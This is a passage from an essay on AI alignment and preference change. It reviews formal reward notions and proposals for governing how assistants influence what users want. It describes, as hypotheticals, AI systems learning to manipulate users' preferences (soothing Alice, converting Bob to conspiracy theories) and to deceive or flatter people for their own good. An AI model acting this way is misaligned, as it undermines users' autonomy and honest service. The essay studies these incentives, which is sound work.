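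| Myopic reward | Alice as she is now, for this week only | Encourage, 4 to −10 |
| Privileged reward | Whichever Alice the designers consider the right judge | Depends on their choice |
| ParetoUD | Every Alice she could become, each with a veto | Leave her alone |

The last notion, whose full name is Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability, accepts a policy only if no possible Alice scores it lower than having no assistant. This rules out both soothing, which worried Alice vetoes, and encouragement, which soothed Alice vetoes. With these numbers, mixing the two doesn't help, because any amount of soothing that would satisfy one Alice is too much or too little for the other. The council that required a majority both before and after a campaign had the same problem.

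Final reward serves Alice's original preferences worst, because it counts only the preferences she has after the assistant has changed her. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary training on human ratings resembles final reward, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when it has already affected them.

Under real-time scoring, which policy is better depends on how many weeks the training counts. Over four weeks, soothing scores 14 and encouragement 16, but over five weeks, soothing scores 22 and encouragement 20. Carroll and colleagues proved a general result for cases with two states of mind, a permanent change and no element of chance. If the average score after the change is higher than any the system could achieve without it, then over a long enough period every highest-scoring policy will change the person. Counting a shorter period removes that incentive but can create others.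 A system trained only to maximize the next click on a website will choose a misleading headline, though readers will then trust the site less and click less later.

Five of the eight notions could protect worried Alice by encouraging her, if the designers choose her as the privileged judge. But adopting one of them because of her case alone would be rash. Suppose Alice's only problem is a terror of food, so the "fast food" is an ordinary lunch and a good therapist would soothe her. If the numbers stay the same, initial reward would have the assistant encourage her fear. Carroll and colleagues use another of their examples to point out that changing the story without changing the mathematics can make the same influence look desirable. So the mathematics can't always show which influence is legitimate.

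Initial reward, which scores outcomes only by the preferences people had when first measured, has further problems. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but once the system has shown him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. If the developers first measure his preferences after his conversion, a system that maximises initial reward will keep him converted, and convert him again if he drifts back. Derek, in an example adapted from Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life. The system makes him a poet and keeps him one, however miserable he becomes. Getting what he asked for changes Derek's mind, even though the system isn't rewarded for changing it, so ignoring people's later preferences doesn't stop a system from altering them.

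Carroll and colleagues concluded that each of the eight notions of alignment they compared either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They were cautiously optimistic, because people manage without a theory to help friends whose preferences change. They also suggested that if a system has no course of action that every version of a person would accept, its developers should ask whether to build it at all.

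### Do AI systems change what people want?

Alice is imaginary, and Carroll and colleagues offered their examples as proof of what can go wrong, not as measurements. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several standards to replace preference satisfaction, but they have done less to show that AI systems change what people want.

Much of the evidence from real platforms is older. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing people's feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In a randomised study before the 2018 American elections, people who lost access to Facebook consumed less news, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Kanwal and Tran also cite findings that recommender systems make people's consumption more alike without making them more satisfied.

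These studies show changes in mood, attitudes and behavior, but they don't clearly show that people's desires changed. Someone who writes gloomier posts after reading gloomy ones may still want what she wanted the week before, and a person who reads less news without Facebook may just come across less of it.

Kanwal and Tran cite a more recent finding that access to generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made the work less varied as a whole. This is again a change in what people do, and someone who lets a chatbot suggest her plots may still want to write the same kind of story as before.

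Even if an AI system persuaded many people to give money to a charity, their donations wouldn't show that they had acquired a new want. The donations would be better evidence of influence than survey answers, because they cost the donors something. But a woman who already wanted to help sick children might give because the system convinced her that this charity does it well. Her belief about the charity would have changed while her aim stayed the same, like the shopper who learns that a cleanser works without rubbing. Other donors might have come to care about something new, but the size of their gifts wouldn't distinguish them from her. Also, when the goal is to raise money, persuading people is the system's task. In Alice's case the task is to satisfy her, and the danger is that changing her mind turns out to be a good way to do it. The donations would show that the system could influence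 people, but not that ordinary training leads systems to use this ability.

Carroll and colleagues' model has a similar ambiguity. They let θ stand for anything that affects a person's evaluations, including beliefs, emotions and hunger, because the usual ways of learning from human ratings don't separate these from preferences. So θ can change even when a person's preferences haven't, for example because they have just eaten.

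Better evidence that an AI system changes what people want would come from an experiment that gave the system to one group and not to another, took it away after several months, and then offered both groups the same choices with the same information. If the first group still chose differently, we would have reason to think the system had changed what they wanted. The Americans who kept buying the coffee brands of their youth after they moved provide something close to this kind of evidence.

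### Preferences about how one's preferences change

Alice's first request, that the assistant refuse things she would later want, was partly about her future self. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that AI research needs to take into account people's attitudes toward their own preferences. They distinguish *meta-preferences*, which are about what preferences to have, from *preference-change preferences*, which are about how one's preferences form. Someone with racist instincts may have a meta-preference for losing them. Someone with a preference-change preference may be happy to become a vegetarian by reading about farms, but not through subliminal messages in cooking videos.

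A company can appeal to these attitudes without circularity. If Alice is worried and asks the assistant to help her stop feeling guilty about an occasional burger, and it does, the company can cite her request. She is like the woman who signed up for a course because she wished she could enjoy opera. If the assistant soothes Alice without asking her, the company can't make the same defence by citing what she says afterwards.

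Franklin and colleagues warn, however, that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one, so a vague wish to be slimmer doesn't settle what Alice should eat on her birthday. An assistant that can ease her worries about food may also be able to ease her worries about being influenced in this way, much as Zinke's utilitarian would first remove the preference that protected Ann's ambitions. The company therefore has to ask her before the influence starts. But most people have never considered how they would like an assistant to change them, so a box they tick when they install it may not express any real preference.

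Kanwal and Tran go further and propose to govern how preferences change. On their account, a system should try to improve a person's well-being over time, which includes more than satisfied preferences, but it must meet five constraints. In plain words, they are:

1. *Inner coherence*: the system doesn't create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
2. *Reflective endorsement*: the person doesn't reject what happened when she looks back on it.
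3. *Bounded influence*: the system doesn't shift her preferences too far or too fast.
4. *Epistemic integrity*: it doesn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
5. *Empowerment*: when it is unclear what she wants, it keeps her options open.

Soothing Alice may improve her inner coherence, because her values no longer conflict with her appetite. She also counts as endorsing the result, because Kanwal and Tran measure endorsement by her preferences at the end, as final reward does. Epistemic integrity forbids the assistant to tell her falsely that burgers are harmless, but she may know the risks and have stopped caring about them. Empowerment may help if ill health would leave her with fewer options, but it applies mainly when her wishes are uncertain, which they no longer are by the end.

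Kanwal and Tran's proposal has to rely mainly on bounded influence. In each period, they compare the preferences people would have on average with the system to those they would have under some baseline, and call the distance between them Δ. The system must keep Δ below a fixed limit in every period and the sum of the Δs within a total budget. If each period is a week, and Alice's attitude to fast food shifts by 0.1 and stays there for ten weeks, the assistant has used up 1.0 of its budget.

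This would prevent a sudden conversion, and a small enough budget would prevent a slow one too. But it measures how much a person changes, not whether the change is good, so curing a terror of food would use as much of the budget as making a sick woman indifferent to her health. Its effect also depends on the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran allow to vary with the setting. For a teaching program, they suggest it might be what a human tutor would do. They admit that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for someone already caught in addiction or violence. They criticise ParetoUD for always allowing a system to do nothing, which they think would often be the result in practice. They avoid that result only by building judgements about which changes are acceptable into their constraints, and they acknowledge those judgements.

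### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role instead of trying to match anyone's preferences. A general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant would do, and everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on what that is. A system with a narrower job should follow standards that fit that job.

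This gives plausible advice about Alice. A good human assistant wouldn't wear down her worries to make her easier to please. If she asked for a burger after telling him to refuse such requests, he would probably remind her of her instruction, ask whether she had changed her mind, and then order it. A dietitian in a clinic might press her harder, while a waiter would just bring the food. In each case, whether the conduct is right doesn't depend on Alice's later satisfaction, so the justification isn't circular.

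But people learn what to expect of an assistant partly from the assistants they have. If everyone grows up with software that soothes them, they may come to see soothing as part of an assistant's job and sincerely agree to it when consulted. The negotiators would then need reasons for the norm besides their familiarity with it. Kazeev and Phan raise a different worry, that people with bad values may simply endorse those values when they negotiate.

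Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want richer information about what people care about than a ranking of options provides. A ranking can reflect a value, an addiction, social pressure or a passing fad, without showing which. They also object that written principles such as "be helpful" are ambiguous. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the principle doesn't settle whether the system should help the student pass or learn. They propose instead *thick models of value*, which represent why people value things and how their values fit together. When someone asks for help with healthy living, an assistant might find out whether she wants vitality and the pleasure of exercise, or just better test results.

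Their main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a procedure in which a language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. Some participants began with an instruction, such as telling her not to do it because of the Bible, but on reflection said they would pay attention to things like whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another in that situation would become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a graph and used it to find the values that people collectively considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

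That agreement is encouraging, but it came from people who had been through the procedure, and a fair procedure can still reach a wrong answer. The interviewer may also suggest ideas that people didn't have before. Edelman and colleagues raise this problem about systems that rely on plain text, where a user may accept the model's suggestion and the system then treats it as her own value. They hope that a clearer account of what counts as a value will help, but acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical.

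Their approach offers a way to judge Alice's change of mind without asking how satisfied she is. They suggest that a new value may improve on an old one if it corrects an error or supplies something the old one left out. If Alice used to think a good life meant never enjoying food, learning to enjoy it might supply something she had missed. If she has only stopped caring about her health, it is hard to see what error she has corrected. Poetry lessons have to be defended in a similar way, by arguing that poetry is worth liking. Both arguments face the same difficulty, because people who disagree about what is worth caring about will also disagree about what counts as an error.

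Kazeev and Phan propose that AI should follow people's aspirations instead of the preferences they reveal when they rate answers. Most people say they want accurate and honest advice, even though they reward flattery. Kazeev and Phan would therefore train systems to be competent, judging them by results where possible, and would require them to be accurate, honest and lawful. While still meeting these requirements, systems could adapt to local customs and to reasonable differences over values, such as how much to rely on one's family in old age.

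Kazeev and Phan saw that a system pursuing only good results will learn to deceive people for their own good, just as a doctor might exaggerate how well a medicine works to make her patient more likely to take it. They therefore treat honesty as a limit that no benefit can override. This would rule out an assistant that kept Alice on her diet by inventing dangers, as well as one that soothed her with false reassurance or misleading omissions.

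The floor is less helpful if the assistant is honest. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines which results count, but Alice's goal has changed. The assistant has failed by her first goal and done well by her second. The campaign gave 250 residents a taste for racing without telling any lies, and an honest assistant might likewise make Alice fond of fast food by accurately describing how good the fries are.

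Some of their evidence for distrusting people's preferences is also weaker than it looks. They cite a survey in which about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through personal connections was common. These respondents were describing what happens, and many of them may hate it. Their figures on physical punishment are more relevant, since about 30 per cent of adults worldwide believe it is necessary for raising a child properly. But this is still a belief about what works, so some of these adults might change their minds if they were better informed.

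### Should developers choose people's values?

Each of these proposals requires someone to decide which influences, roles or values are good, and that will often be the developer. This is the main reason for deferring to what people say they want. A few companies build assistants for a very large number of people who disagree about religion, politics and how to live. A company that overrules its users for the sake of their deeper values may be mistaken, or may interpret those values in a way that suits its business. Even an honest mistake would affect everyone who uses the product.

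*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that won't let its owner buy meat because that would violate its rules. The owner is subject to a standard she doesn't accept, and few people would find that more acceptable because ethics experts had chosen the standard carefully.

Developers who defer to what people say they want still have choices to make. Alice has told the assistant to refuse her requests for fast food, and has also told it to order some. Whoever decides which instruction it follows also decides which of her desires has authority. Developers also choose whose ratings to collect, when to collect them and how far ahead the training optimizes. Kazeev and Phan point out that following aggregate preferences means, in practice, following those of whichever raters the company paid for. A developer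 who defers to stated preferences may therefore exercise a good deal of power over people's values without appearing to.

A rule about how a system may influence people needn't dictate what they may want. Suppose the assistant is forbidden to try to make Alice easier to satisfy, but will order whatever she asks for once it has reminded her of her earlier instruction. She still has the final say over her dinner. The assistant's developers lose only the right to train it to change her and then cite her contentment in their defence. Anyone who objects to developers choosing people's values has a reason to support such a rule, because a developer who is free to change what people say they want doesn't defer to them by giving it to them.

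This answers only part of the worry, because somebody still has to decide when a reminder becomes nagging, or when an accurate description of fries becomes an attempt to change Alice's mind. The people affected could decide by voting or deliberation. Steingrüber and Baum ask whether this would be better than leaving the decision to experts. They distinguish choosing the rules from the technique used to build them into a system. Training on human ratings is only a technique of this kind, so using it doesn't make a system democratic.

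They focus on the argument that democratic procedures prevent illegitimate coercion, and they think its supporters have to establish four claims:

1. Developers can coerce users through the rules they give an AI system.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure can justify it.
4. Relying on experts can't prevent it.

They find problems with all four. The owner who wants meat isn't coerced if she can easily use another assistant or walk to the butcher, just as a vegan supermarket doesn't coerce anyone who can shop elsewhere. Experts could therefore prevent coercion by ensuring that people can choose among differently designed systems. A democratic procedure also needs rules, such as one person, one vote, and people may reasonably disagree about those too. If voters can agree only on a few vague principles, someone will have to fill in the details, which again risks coercion.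 Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining experts' judgement with public participation and safeguards against monopolies.

A vote on what AI assistants may do is less of a check on them if the assistants have shaped the voters' opinions. Williams's critical theory principle was meant to rule out justifications that rest on acceptance produced in this way. The assistants' influence would also weaken one practical argument for voting. Under certain conditions, a large group is more likely than a small one to reach the right answer by majority vote, but the standard version of this result requires people to judge independently of one another. If most voters have discussed the question with the same assistant, they may all make the same mistake.

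Being able to choose among assistants also protects people less well against influence than against refusal. The woman whose assistant won't buy meat knows it has refused her, so she has a reason to switch, but Alice may see no reason to leave an assistant that has made her content. Competition could even make things worse if the companies best at making people easy to satisfy keep the most customers. To tell whether an assistant has served people or merely changed them, a regulator would need to know what they wanted before they used it and what similar people who never used it want.
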